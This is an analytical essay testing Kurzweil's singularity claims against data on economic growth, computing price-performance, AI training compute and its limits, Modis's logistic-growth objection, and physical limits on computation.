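One slow quarter-century doesn't rule out a later surge, so the Yale economist William Nordhaus looked for early signs of one. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), he defines the singularity as economic growth above 20% a year. His model has two inputs, labour and information capital, meaning computers and software. Its most important parameter is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily producers can replace one input with the other when their relative cost changes.

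If this elasticity is below 1, labour becomes the bottleneck. Computers get ever cheaper, but their share of income shrinks towards zero and growth per person dies away. At exactly 1, growth is steady. Above 1, capital's share of income rises towards 100%, and output Y approaches

Y = cAK,

where K is the amount of information capital, A is its quality and c is a constant. Suppose that A starts at 1 and improves at a constant rate h, and that people invest a fraction s of output in more capital. Ignoring depreciation, the growth rate of output is then

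h + s · c · exp(ht).

Nordhaus's singularity is therefore a case of double exponential growth. In his example, where computers improve by 10% a year and the elasticity is 1.25, growth becomes extremely fast after about 70 years.

Nordhaus derived six tests from the model and applied them to American data, most of which ended between 2012 and 2015.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | What the data showed | Result |
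|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution above 1 | close to 1, too uncertain to call | ambiguous |
| Productivity growth speeding up | peaked in the 1950s; 1.0% a year in 2000–14 | negative |
| Capital's share of income rising | up about half a percentage point a year since 2000 | positive |
| Capital growing ever faster relative to output | ratio slowly falling since 1960 | negative |
| Information capital's share of all capital rising | rising, especially software and other intellectual property | positive |
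| Hidden productivity gains outside the computer industry | no broad sign of them | negative |

For the two positive tests, he extended the trends to see when they would reach the levels that go with explosive growth. Capital's share of income would reach 80% in 2100, give or take 20 years, and information capital would take more than a century. He concluded that the singularity is not near.

The negative result on productivity is strong evidence that the whole economy was not already accelerating. The estimate of 2100 has much weaker support. It assumes that capital's share will keep rising at a constant speed, whereas in the model capital accumulates faster and faster. It also extrapolates from a trend of only about 15 years.

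Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* extends Nordhaus's tests to July 2026 with 12 indicators, three of them his. The Lab dropped the elasticity of substitution and the hidden productivity gains because they are hard to measure. It dropped the ratio of capital to output because the ratio could move either way. In an automated economy each unit of capital would eventually produce more, so the ratio would fall. Nordhaus's own equation supports this, since K/Y equals 1/(cA) and falls as A rises. His negative result on that test is therefore probably weak evidence against a singularity.

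The Lab rates two indicators as strong evidence of a transformation, four as mild and six as neutral, and finds "no decisive evidence" overall. The two strong indicators, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business capital, were already rising before the recent AI boom. The Lab compares current values with those from around 2010, so the continuation of an older trend can be rated as strong evidence. Growth in output and productivity, where a transformation would eventually have to appear, is still in its normal range.

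Other recent figures are consistent with this. The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, an article from The Economist, estimates that American productivity grew by about 1.9% in 2025, just below its long-run average. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* likens the recent gains to those of 2009, when working hours fell faster than output, and contrasts them with those of the 1990s, when output growth sped up.

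An intelligence explosion could still come later, but Kurzweil's first claim is that change has been accelerating for centuries. If so, the acceleration should already be visible in the economic data.

### Why cheap computing may not speed up the economy

The Australian economist John Quiggin has an explanation for how computing can improve quickly with little effect on the economy. *The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin, 2026) reissues *Singularity draft review* (2005), his review of Kurzweil's book, with a new introduction. He argued in 2005 that progress outside computing had become very slow. He said Americans were spending more time in their cars than a generation earlier, and that nothing from recent biotechnology compared with penicillin or the contraceptive pill.

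Whether computing can pull the rest of the economy along depends, he argues, on the elasticity of demand for computation, ε, which measures how strongly demand responds to price. If P is the price and Q the quantity that people buy, then a constant elasticity means that

Q is proportional to P^(−ε), so spending, PQ, is proportional to P^(1−ε).

Suppose the price of computing halves every two years, so that it falls about a thousandfold in twenty. Total spending on computing then quadruples if the price elasticity of demand is 1.2, but falls to a quarter if it is 0.8. In the second case, computing becomes nearly free and adds less and less to growth. Growth continues at its usual 3% or so only if the elasticity stays very close to 1, a condition Quiggin calls a knife-edge.

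In 2005 he thought the elasticity was slightly above 1. He didn't rule out very fast growth, because technical progress in communications had jumped from 4 or 5% a year to 70% around 1990, when the whole industry became digital. But he also saw why the elasticity might stay near 1. In weather forecasting, for example, each equal gain in accuracy requires multiplying the computing power used, so even an exponential fall in the price of computing produces only steady progress.

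Quiggin's *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2026) applies the question to AI companies, which sell their service by the token, a small piece of text. Tokens have become far cheaper and demand is growing fast, but perhaps not fast enough to pay for the data centres. Quiggin describes two scenarios. In the first, AI takes over the economy. In the second, it transforms a few fields such as coding and mathematics but leaves most others largely unaffected, and investors lose most of their money. He finds the second a bit more plausible at present, linking to a chart by Paul Kedrosky that shows spending on tokens flattening, but says nobody can tell for sure.

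A commenter on *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2005), an earlier version of the argument, wrote that computing had grown from a few government machines in the 1940s to something in every car and phone. The commenter argued that computing's share of the economy had clearly risen, so the elasticity must have been above 1. That is a fair reading of the past, but a new product can spread quickly for decades and then run out of new uses.

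A better reply is that the elasticity depends on what computers can do. A faster word processor competes with other word processors, whereas an AI system that could do an accountant's whole job would compete with accountants. In Nordhaus's model, if consumers merely prefer to buy more computing, the growth rate of the whole economy can approach that of the computing sector but cannot accelerate indefinitely. If computers replace workers in production, including the production of more computers, growth can keep speeding up. Past demand for computing is therefore weak evidence about demand for human-level AI, and Quiggin himself expects AI to take over the economy if super-intelligent agents are built. His argument explains why cheap computing alone need not transform the economy, but it gives no reason to think that such agents won't arrive.

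## Whether computing power followed Kurzweil's curve

Kurzweil's second claim, that computing gets cheaper at an ever faster rate, is the easiest to check because he published a formula for it in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*. The formula predicted that $1,000 would buy about 10¹⁶ calculations per second in 2023 and 10¹⁷ in 2026, with price-performance doubling about every eleven months. The price-performance of real hardware was around a hundred times lower than predicted in 2023 and several hundred times lower by the end of 2025. The largest AI training runs have nevertheless grown faster than Kurzweil's curve, because companies have spent far more on them each year.

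### What $1,000 buys

Any comparison depends on what counts as a calculation. Chips work faster on shorter numbers, so the same chip has several official speeds. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses 32-bit numbers but notes that AI training usually runs at lower precision and therefore faster. The figures below are peak speeds for 8-bit numbers, which favours Kurzweil. The prices cover only the chip, not the rest of the server or the electricity.

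According to the essay *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025), Kurzweil's record of the best machines ends in 2023 with Google's TPU v5e chip. In Bessemer's interview *AI escape velocity*, he said the chip performs 130 billion calculations per second per dollar. That figure is consistent with the chip's peak of 393 trillion 8-bit operations per second if the chip cost about $3,000. The price can only be an estimate because Google rented out these chips and did not sell them.

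Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI, estimates an average for all AI chips sold in each quarter, weighted by spending. It counts bit-operations, meaning operations multiplied by the length of the numbers in bits, so dividing by eight gives 8-bit operations. Its data end in 2025, so the last row of the table extends its trend of 49% a year to the end of 2026.

| Hardware | Date | Calculations per second for $1,000 | Kurzweil's formula | Shortfall | Years behind |
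|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v5e, Kurzweil's figure | 2023 | 1.3 × 10¹⁴ | 1.1 × 10¹⁶ | 80 times | 6 |
| Average AI chip | early 2023 | 0.7 × 10¹⁴ | 1.1 × 10¹⁶ | 150 times | 7 |
| Average AI chip | end of 2025 | 1.8 × 10¹⁴ | 1.1 × 10¹⁷ | 630 times | 9 |
| TPU v6e, the best value | end of 2025 | 4.5 × 10¹⁴ | 1.1 × 10¹⁷ | 240 times | 7 |
| Average AI chip, trend extended | end of 2026 | 2.6 × 10¹⁴ | 2.4 × 10¹⁷ | 940 times | 9 |

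The last column shows how much earlier the formula reached the same level. The TPU v6e is probably the fairest match for Kurzweil's record, which tracks the best machine of each year. But its price is what Google pays its manufacturing partners, and an outside buyer would have paid more. Most of the money goes to Nvidia, whose high profit margins lower the average.

No reasonable adjustment closes the gap. Converting the prices to early-2000s dollars would narrow it by less than a factor of two, while including whole servers would widen it. Using 32-bit numbers doesn't help either. AMD's RX 7600, a gaming graphics card that cost $270 in 2023, provides about 0.8 × 10¹⁴ per $1,000. The table already includes the saving Kurzweil expected from specialised neural-network hardware, because the AI chips in it are hardware of that kind.

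Most of the error built up after Kurzweil published the formula. He writes in his 2024 book that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as in 2005, after inflation, but the formula predicts a gain of about 220,000 times between 2005 and 2023. The gain was therefore about 20 times smaller than predicted. The total shortfall is a factor of 80, which suggests that the curve was already about four times too high when he published it.

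Kurzweil nevertheless says in Science Friday's *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024) that computing is on track for 2029, when he expected machines to reach the trillion calculations per second that he thought human abilities required. By his own latest figure, 135 billion calculations per second per dollar, a trillion cost about seven dollars in 2024. He may have meant a trillion for one dollar, which is a reasonable extrapolation for 2029. But that equals 10¹⁵ for $1,000, a tenth of what his 2005 book required. The book's formula had predicted that level for about 2020, nine years earlier.

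If the average chip keeps improving by 49% a year, $1,000 will buy 10¹⁶ calculations per second in about 2036, thirteen years after the formula's date. Epoch AI's margin of error, 36% to 66% a year, gives a range of 2034 to 2039. On the same 49% trend, $1,000 would not buy 10¹⁷ until about 2042, whereas Kurzweil expected it in the early 2030s in the book's main text.

The target for 2045 is much further from being met. Kurzweil needed 10²⁶ calculations per second for $1,000, but growth of 49% a year would give less than 10¹⁸. *Halfway to the Singularity* gives 10¹⁵ or 10¹⁶ as most likely, which seems too pessimistic because progress would have to slow sharply from its present rate.

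### Whether the growth rate was ever rising

Kurzweil had good reasons in 2005 to think that progress was accelerating. Nordhaus's *The Progress of Computing* had traced computing costs back to hand calculation and early machines such as Herman Hollerith's tabulator, which processed about one census card every two seconds in an 1889 test. Nordhaus estimated that computing had improved by a factor of one trillion to five trillion since 1900. Little of that gain came before 1940, but performance for a given cost then rose by close to 50% a year until 2002.

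In *Superexponential long-term trends in information technology* (2011), Béla Nagy, Doyne Farmer and colleagues analyzed six series covering data storage, transmission and computing speed, most reaching back to the 19th century. In all six, they rejected growth at a constant percentage rate but could not reject growth with shrinking doubling times.

This is evidence against a plain exponential over the whole period, but it is weaker evidence for Kurzweil's formula, because a single change of pace would produce the same result. Suppose progress was slow until about 1940, when electronic computers arrived, and then ran at a steady 50% a year. On a logarithmic scale, a smooth upward curve would fit the century better than a straight line, which would fit badly, even though the growth rate had changed only once. The two accounts differ mainly in what they predict next. Kurzweil's curve keeps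 getting steeper, while growth after a single change of pace follows a straight line.

Later data favour the straight line. The table converts several estimates into doubling times.

| Estimate | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus | 1940–2002 | 1.7 years |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, instructions per dollar | up to 2008 | 1.7 years |
| AI Impacts, longer trend | 25 years to 2017 | 1.2 years |
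| AI Impacts, cheapest 32-bit hardware | about 2011–2017 | 3.0–4.8 years |
| Epoch AI, all graphics processors | 2006–2021 | 2.5 years |
| Kurzweil's record | 2005–2023 | 1.3 years |
| Epoch AI, average AI chip | 2023–2025 | 1.7 years |
| Kurzweil's formula | 2023 | 0.9 years |

AI Impacts' *2017 trend in the cost of computing* (2017) reports the slow period in the 2010s, and AI Impacts' summary of older studies gives the estimate by Sandberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. For graphics processors used in machine learning, Epoch AI found a somewhat shorter doubling time of 2.1 years. These estimates cover different kinds of hardware, so small differences between them mean little. But none of the recent estimates is close to the formula's eleven months, and the latest matches Nordhaus's rate for the 20th century almost exactly.

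Three years is a short period for judging a trend, especially because progress comes in jumps. Epoch AI finds that price-performance rose by only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. But a longer comparison gives the same result. Nvidia's GB300 of 2025 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 and has roughly 200 times the performance. Its price-performance is therefore about 37 times higher, which amounts to one doubling every 1.7 years.

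Kurzweil's shorter doubling time may be partly due to the switch in number formats. If his 2005 machine handled 32-bit numbers and the TPU v5e 8-bit ones, a factor of four in his 11,200-fold gain could come from simpler arithmetic. Without that factor, his doubling time would be about nineteen months instead of sixteen. The gain is useful because AI models can run on short numbers, but with only eight bits left, chip designers cannot keep shortening them for long.

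His 2024 chart also starts in 1939. He says this keeps the machines comparable, since all of them are programmable, and that the trend goes back at least to the 1880s. In his 2005 formula, however, price-performance in 1900 took more than four years to double. Starting in 1939 leaves out the decades of slow growth that gave the old chart much of its upward bend.

The recent boom also tests his reason for expecting acceleration. In his model, the growth rate of computing power rises in proportion to the money and effort put into it. According to Epoch AI, spending on AI chips rose from about $39 billion in 2023 to $196 billion in 2025, yet price-performance has improved at its long-run rate. The test isn't conclusive, because new chips take years to design, so some of the effect may appear later, and much of the extra money became profit for Nvidia. A defender could also argue that the current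 method of making chips is near the end of its S-curve and that a better one will restore the old acceleration. But computing for AI moved from general processors to graphics processors and then to dedicated AI chips during these two decades, and computing power still fell behind the formula.

### Why training runs grew so much faster

This slow progress may surprise people who follow AI, because the computation used to train leading models has grown so quickly. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, estimates that it has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. In Kurzweil's formula, price-performance grows only about 2.1-fold a year.

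The difference comes from higher spending. The cost of a leading training run has grown by a factor of 3.5 a year, while the computation a dollar buys has grown by a factor of about 1.5. Multiplying the two gives 5.2, close to the observed growth. Since 2020, the computation used in leading runs has increased about 10,000-fold. Cheaper chips account for roughly a factor of ten, and higher spending for a factor of a thousand.

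Companies spend the extra money on running more chips at once and for longer, so the delay in cheap hardware has not delayed AI by the same number of years. Kurzweil predicted when a $1,000 machine would match the power of a brain, but a company can develop AI in a data centre that costs billions. The largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. At peak speed that is 3 × 10²¹ 8-bit operations per second, or 300,000 times Kurzweil's estimate for a brain.

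As of July 2026, the largest training run that Epoch AI knew of took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It produced Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI had released a year earlier. An Nvidia H100 chip performs about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second at its peak. If the chips averaged 40% of that, the run needed about 350 million chip-hours, which would cost roughly $700 million at $2 an hour. If the largest run grew fivefold each year, it would reach about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by the end of 2026. Companies now rarely publish how much computing their training runs use, so someone may already have reached that level.

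### What could slow the growth

Epoch AI wrote in November 2026 that the trends in computation, cost and power "appear set to continue through 2030". If the computation used in the largest training run keeps growing fivefold a year from Grok 4's level, it will reach about 7 × 10²⁹ FLOP at the start of 2030. With costs rising 3.5-fold a year, that run would cost around $200 billion, about as much as the world spent on AI chips in 2025. Investors might pay that if AI revenues keep rising quickly. Epoch AI treats investment in the largest run as one of three main uncertainties in its projections of how many large models companies will train by 2030.

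Chip production is growing more slowly than training runs. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. A training run that grows fivefold a year must therefore double its share of the supply each year. Developers still have some room to do this. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, for research, training and serving customers combined, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. But a company that starts with an eighth of the world's supply can double its share only three times. It could also devote more of its own chips to a single run, leaving fewer for its customers and other research.

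Training runs also can't keep getting longer, because a run that takes too long is overtaken by one that a rival starts later with better chips and methods. Longer runs have contributed about a third of the growth in training computation since 2018, according to Epoch AI, which thinks this could end around 2027. Without longer runs, training computation would grow about three times a year instead of five, unless developers made up the difference with more chips.

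A one-gigawatt data centre, which uses as much power as about a million American homes, takes about two years to build, so the sites for 2028 need to be under way now. Six months of training on Colossus 2, at 40% of its peak, would give about 10²⁸ FLOP, enough to stay on the trend into 2027. Meta's Hyperion should have the capacity of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028. Six months there would give about 2.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, but the trend requires 6 × 10²⁸ by the middle of that year. Developers could make up the difference by linking several sites or training with numbers stored in fewer bits, but the computing capacity of the largest single site is growing only a little more than twofold a year.

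Electricity may become the hardest limit by 2030. A six-month run of 7 × 10²⁹ FLOP would draw about 75 gigawatts, or around 15% of average American electricity use, assuming roughly a gigawatt for every 1.5 million H100s. Even if more efficient chips cut this several times over, it would still far exceed the power available at any present site. When Science Friday asked Kurzweil about energy, he said that solar and wind power together double every four years. At its current rate, training computation grows more than 600 times in four years, so cheap renewable power doesn't remove the problem.

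Growth of five times a year until 2030 therefore looks unlikely, but so does a sudden stop. If the trend holds through 2026 and growth then slows to three times a year, the largest training run will still reach about 1.4 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the start of 2030, nearly 300 times as much as Grok 4 used.

Higher spending could even keep one of Kurzweil's milestones close to schedule. He expected that in the early 2030s, the new computers made in a single year would match the combined computing power of all human brains, which he estimated at 10²⁶ calculations per second. The AI chips sold in 2025 can together perform about 3 × 10²² 8-bit operations per second. If the computing power sold each year kept growing by a factor of 2.5, it would reach his figure in about 2034, despite his error about prices. But with price-performance improving by only 49% a year, buyers would then have to spend about $19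 trillion a year on AI chips, nearly a hundred times as much as in 2025.

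## The objection that growth is logistic, not exponential

Nothing physical can keep doubling forever, so every exponential trend must eventually slow. Theodore Modis, who compiled the milestones on one of Kurzweil's charts, thinks this alone rules out the singularity. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), he argues that all natural growth follows S-curves and that an apparent exponential is just the early part of one. He is right that a ceiling must exist, but the objection works only if the ceiling is low, and the early part of a growth curve gives very little information about how high the ceiling is.

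### A limit of seven to ten times

Modis agrees that an exponential has no knee. He uses "knee" for the moment when a process that still looks exponential begins to affect society seriously, and tries to locate that moment on the S-curve. When growth reaches 13% of its ceiling, the matching exponential is 15% above the logistic curve, a gap he thinks most people would notice. A trend that still looks exponential must therefore be below about 13% of its ceiling.

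In *There Will Be No Singularity*, Modis also sets a lower limit on how far a process must have grown before it can matter much to society. He puts it at 10% of the process's final size, by analogy with a tree seedling, which can easily be eaten or trodden on while it is less than a tenth of its final height. He concludes that any trend now approaching its knee can grow only by a further factor of seven to ten, and he can think of no trend for which that much growth would be alarming.

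The 13% figure implies only that the ceiling is at least seven times the present level, and it could be a trillion times. Any upper limit on the ceiling comes entirely from the 10% rule, which computing has already broken. By 1970, banks, airlines and the Apollo programme depended on computers. At the 50% a year that Nordhaus estimated, price-performance then rose more than 400,000-fold by 2002, so computers already mattered at less than 0.001% of their 2002 level. The seedling is in danger because it is small compared with a rabbit, regardless of how tall the tree will grow.

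### The milestone forecast

Modis also looks for the bend in history. He assumes that all the milestones on his list are equally important, and defines importance as the change a milestone brings multiplied by the years until the next one. The change is then

change = I/Δt,

where I is the same constant for every milestone and Δt is the gap that follows it. He plots this change against the milestone's number on the list and fits two curves, an exponential and the bell-shaped rate of growth of a logistic. As *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History* points out, the data can be read either as the first half of a logistic curve or as a run-up to a singularity. Modis chose the logistic, which in the 2012 chapter peaks in the 1990s.

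| Next milestones | Logistic forecast | Exponential forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 29th | 2033 | 2009 |
| 30th | 2078 | 2015 |
| 31st | 2146 | 2018 |
| 32nd | 2270 | 2020 |
| 33rd | 2515 | 2021 |

In the exponential forecast, change grows exponentially with the milestone number, not with time. Each gap between milestones is a little less than half the one before, so the change becomes infinite in about 2023. Plotted against calendar time, this is a hyperbola, like the one Korotayev fitted. Modis notes in his update of *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* that the milestones due in 2008, 2015 and 2018 never appeared. Their absence is evidence against a hyperbola ending in the 2020s, but not against ordinary exponential growth. Modis also decided what qualified as a milestone, and someone else might have counted the smartphone.

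Modis's own forecast has shifted too. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he counts AI as a new milestone and dates it to 2023, ten years earlier than the logistic forecast. He refitted the curve to 14 milestones, starting with the domestication of fire, and the peak now falls between the Internet in 1995 and AI in 2023, or around 2015 by interpolation. In *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (2026), he repeats the fit and expects the next cluster of milestones around 2050, probably in bioengineering, neuroscience, nanotechnology and quantum computing.

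Modis's data do not yet show the decline he predicts. The last four gaps on the 2026 list are 103, 46, 46 and 28 years, so by his own definition the change after the Internet was the fastest so far. However, the gaps are shrinking more slowly. Over the whole list, each gap is on average 2.2 times as long as the next, but the last two steps together shortened the gap only by a factor of 1.6, from 46 years to 28. This is weak evidence for a peak, because if Modis had dated AI to 2012, when neural networks began to win image-recognition contests, the last gap would be 17 years and most of the slowdown would disappear.

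The choice of milestones also remains a problem. ChatGPT supplied 25 of the 128 events used in the 2025 fit, though Modis checked and edited them. In 2012 he acknowledged that the crowding of recent milestones might be an illusion, after an acquaintance told him that Facebook was as important as the Internet.

### When the bend becomes visible

A short calculation shows how long a logistic curve can pass for an exponential. Let g be the growth rate while X is small, K the ceiling and t₀ the date of the inflection point. The logistic curve and its early exponential, E, are

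X(t) = K/[1 + exp(−g(t − t₀))]

E(t) = K · exp(g(t − t₀)).

Dividing one by the other gives

X/E = 1/[1 + exp(g(t − t₀))] = 1 − X/K.

A quantity growing logistically is 5% below the exponential when it reaches 5% of its ceiling, and 20% below at 20%. If measurements can be wrong by 20%, no single measurement can distinguish the two curves until the quantity has reached about a fifth of its ceiling.

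Taking many measurements makes it easier to tell a logistic curve from an exponential, because random errors partly cancel. But nobody knows the true exponential in advance, and fitting a slightly slower one hides part of the shortfall. In one of his examples, Modis found that an exponential fitted cumulative American oil production about as well as a logistic curve from 1859 until 1951, when cumulative production was roughly 20% of the fitted ceiling. This suggests, as a reasonable rule of thumb, that the two curves are hard to tell apart until growth reaches about a fifth of its ceiling.

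By then the inflection point is close. The table gives the time remaining for two doubling times from the computing data, 1.7 years for the price-performance of AI chips and 5.2 months for the computation in leading training runs.

| Share of ceiling reached | Doubling times until inflection | Price-performance | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10.0 | 17 years | 4.3 years |
| 1% | 6.6 | 11 years | 2.9 years |
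| 10% | 3.2 | 5.4 years | 1.4 years |
| 20% | 2.0 | 3.4 years | 0.9 years |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The height of the ceiling has surprisingly little effect on the date. If D is the doubling time and X₀ the present level, and the ceiling is far above that level, the time until the inflection point is approximately

D · log₂(K/X₀).

A ceiling 1,000 times higher therefore delays the bend by log₂(1,000), or about ten doublings, which take 17 years for price-performance and a little over four years for training runs. If growth stayed logistic, someone unsure whether computing will level off at a thousand or a million times its present level could still date the bend to within two decades.

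None of this favours Kurzweil over Modis, because we would expect a century of smooth exponential growth whether the ceiling were a trillion times higher than the current level or only ten times higher.

### Estimating a ceiling from early data

*Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (Modis 1994) reports some 35,000 fits to simulated data, which Modis and Alain Debecker ran to test how well curve-fitting can find a ceiling. If the data covered at least half of the S-curve and each point was accurate to within 10%, the fit gave the ceiling to within 20% in nine cases out of ten. Half of the S-curve means all the growth up to the inflection point, so fits reach this accuracy only once growth has begun to slow. The simulated data also came from true logistic curves, and nobody knows in advance that a technology will follow one.

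With less of the curve to work from, fits tend to put the ceiling too low. Modis (2007), who had by then been fitting two or three S-curves a day for 22 years, warns in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* that every fitting program has this bias. To compensate, he runs several fits with different weights on the data and keeps the one with the highest ceiling. His forecast for American Nobel laureates was still 18% too low after ten years.

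Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, explain why. They write the growth of any S-curve as

X′ = g · H(X) · X,

where H is a brake that starts at 1 and falls to 0 at the ceiling. Early data reveal g but hardly anything about H, because the brake has barely begun to act. In a logistic curve H falls steadily from the start, so perfect measurements would in principle give the ceiling away. But suppose that H stays at exactly 1 until X reaches half of its ceiling. Growth up to that point is purely exponential, and even infinitely many perfect measurements could not distinguish a ceiling of 10 from a ceiling of 10 million. New products can behave like this if the enthusiasts who buy first have little in common with the majority who buy later.

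When the data don't determine the ceiling, a program fitting a logistic curve tends to place the inflection point near the present and the ceiling near twice the current level. Sandberg and colleagues recommend treating such an estimate as a lower bound on the ceiling, as long as the effect that slows growth increases at least in proportion to the growing quantity, X. They illustrate the bias with decades of forecasts that world oil production was about to peak, and with a July 2020 paper that predicted 14 million COVID-19 infections in total. By September 2021, the count had passed ten times that number.

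Epidemics are a good test because they run their course in months instead of decades, and the size of the population is known. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, fitted a model of infection and lockdown to Spanish cases up to 29 March 2020. The model matched the past well but gave only a 26% chance that the lockdown would make cases peak. Cases peaked about three weeks later. The forecast may still have been reasonable, since Spain closed all non-essential businesses on 30 March, the day after the data ended. The team repeated the exercise with error-free artificial data, and the range of possible futures was still very wide.

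In their model, growth can also slow without approaching a ceiling. A weak lockdown slows an epidemic for a while, and then cases grow exponentially again, at a lower rate than before. The price-performance of computing may have followed a similar pattern, since it seems to have improved slowly in the 2010s and faster since then. Anyone who had fitted an S-curve to it in 2017 would probably have put the ceiling much too low.

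Of three ceilings that Modis himself predicted, one fit the later data and two were too low. From data up to 1988, he predicted that AIDS would level off at 2.3% of American deaths, and the figures up to 1995 followed his curve closely. In 2005 he put the ceiling for Internet use at 72% of Americans and 67% of people in the European Union, but the share is now above 90% in both. In 2012 he expected the number of transistors on a chip to rise at most eightfold before Moore's law ended. Nvidia's largest chip had about 7 billion transistors that year, and each of the two chips in its Blackwell processor of 2024 has 104 billion, 15 times as many.

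### Successive S-curves

Kurzweil answered Modis in *Ray Kurzweil on Modis' 'Why the Singularity Cannot Happen'* (2012), printed after Modis's chapter. He says he had already described the S-curves, and repeats that new methods of computing keep growth exponential. He dismisses most of Modis's examples, such as car accidents and nuclear power, because they aren't information technologies. He also dismisses the number of transistors on a chip, because it applies to only one method of computing. This is a fair answer to the examples, but it makes his whole argument depend on new methods continuing to appear.

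A small model makes the dependence clear. Suppose engineers develop five methods, each of which follows a logistic curve. The ceilings are 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000, and the inflection points come ten years apart, starting in year 0. While it is small, each method grows by 65% a year. Adding the five curves gives these totals:

| Year | Total | Growth over the decade |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.57 | |
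| 10 | 6.7 | 11.7 times |
| 20 | 68 | 10.1 times |
| 30 | 677 | 9.9 times |
| 40 | 6,104 | 9.0 times |
| 50 | 11,044 | 1.8 times |
| 60 | 11,111 | 1.0 times |

For forty years the total grows about tenfold per decade, even though every component is an S-curve. If the series of methods never ended, the total would stay within about 8% of a true exponential, so Kurzweil is right that successive S-curves can add up to exponential growth. But growth stops soon after the last method passes its inflection point, and this is hard to predict from the earlier record. In year 30, removing the fifth method would lower the total by only 10%, so an observer whose measurements were off by 20% could not tell whether a fifth method existed.

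The exponential comes from assuming that each ceiling is ten times the last and that the methods arrive at equal intervals. Changing either assumption changes the overall curve.

| Each new ceiling | Time between methods | Overall growth |
|---|---|---|
| ten times the last | constant | exponential |
| ten times the last | doubles each time | polynomial |
| ten times the last | halves each time | infinite at a finite date |
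| higher by a fixed amount | constant | quadratic |

So replacing one S-curve with another can produce almost any kind of growth, depending on when the discoveries occur. Kurzweil infers their timing from computing's four past handovers. Suppose that, before seeing any handovers, we consider every probability of success equally likely. After four successes in four attempts, the chance that the next k handovers all succeed is 5/(5 + k), which is 83% for one more but only 50% for five more.

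Even this is generous, because computing attracted attention by continuing to improve. Airliners went from propellers to jets in the 1950s and then, with Concorde, to supersonic flight. Concorde stopped flying in 2003 with no successor, and today's airliners cruise at about the same speed as those of 1960. Physics allows faster airliners, but too few passengers would pay to fly on them.

Modis replies that a chain of S-curves sits inside a larger S-curve, which also levels off. New methods should last longest near the middle of the larger curve and replace one another faster as it approaches its ceiling. He applied this rule to Microsoft's operating systems. Windows XP had lasted longest and its successors only a little over half as long, so he concluded that Windows was 69% to 80% exhausted. Windows 10 then went six years without a successor, longer than XP had.

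The rule is also hard to use against Kurzweil, who expects new methods to arrive faster and faster because progress is accelerating. Shorter life cycles would therefore fit both theories and can't help us choose between them.

Modis also expects a lull of slow growth between one S-curve and the next, and in 2012 he predicted a lull of about 20 years for microchips. The slowdown of the 2010s partly fits this prediction, but Nvidia's leading chips still improved at the long-run rate between 2016 and 2025. New methods can start growing well before the old ones finish, as in the five-curve example, in which case there may be no lull.

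### Where the ceiling lies

In a brief comment printed alongside Kurzweil's, Vinge asks what level of computation and software is enough for superhuman intelligence, and whether progress will get that far. This seems the right question, because a logistic curve matters only if its ceiling is close to the level in question or below it. Let h be the level needed for human-level AI. The logistic curve reaches h later than its early exponential by

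log₂[1/(1 − h/K)] doublings.

| Ceiling compared with the human level | Delay in reaching the human level |
|---|---|
| 1,000 times | 0.001 doublings |
| 10 times | 0.15 doublings |
| 2 times | 1 doubling |
| 1.1 times | 3.5 doublings |
| 1.01 times | 6.7 doublings |
| below it | never reached |

Even a ceiling twice as high as the human level would delay human-level machines by just one doubling time compared with exponential growth. A ceiling rules out superhuman machines only if it lies at or below the human level. It does rule out infinite growth, but Kurzweil doesn't predict that.

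For hardware, physics gives some idea of where the ceiling is. Kurzweil's reply to Modis cites the matter and energy needed to process a bit of information, and concludes that computing can still improve by a factor of trillions. The best-known limit of this kind is due to Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, who argued in 1961 that erasing one bit must release at least

kT ln 2

of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, which would pay for about 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second.

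Landauer's minimum is the energy needed to erase one bit, so it does not directly give a limit on FLOP. Multiplying two numbers takes hundreds or thousands of logical steps, and the number of bits erased depends on the circuit's design. A reversible computer, which keeps enough information to run each step backwards, could in principle avoid erasing bits and so escape the limit. Ordinary chips use far more energy than Landauer's minimum, partly to switch quickly and reliably and partly to move data. If each operation erased 1,000 bits at the minimum energy, 20 watts would allow 7 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, which is 700 times Kurzweil's estimate of 10¹⁶ for the brain.

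Present chip technology will reach its limits much sooner. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023), Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated that chips made in the standard way could eventually perform about 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule, roughly 200 times as many as the chips of the time. In *Predicting GPU Performance* (2022), Marius Hobbhahn and Besiroglu expected the speed of a single graphics processor to level off between 2027 and 2035, at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ 32-bit operations a second. The upper figure is about 15 times the speed of Nvidia's H100.

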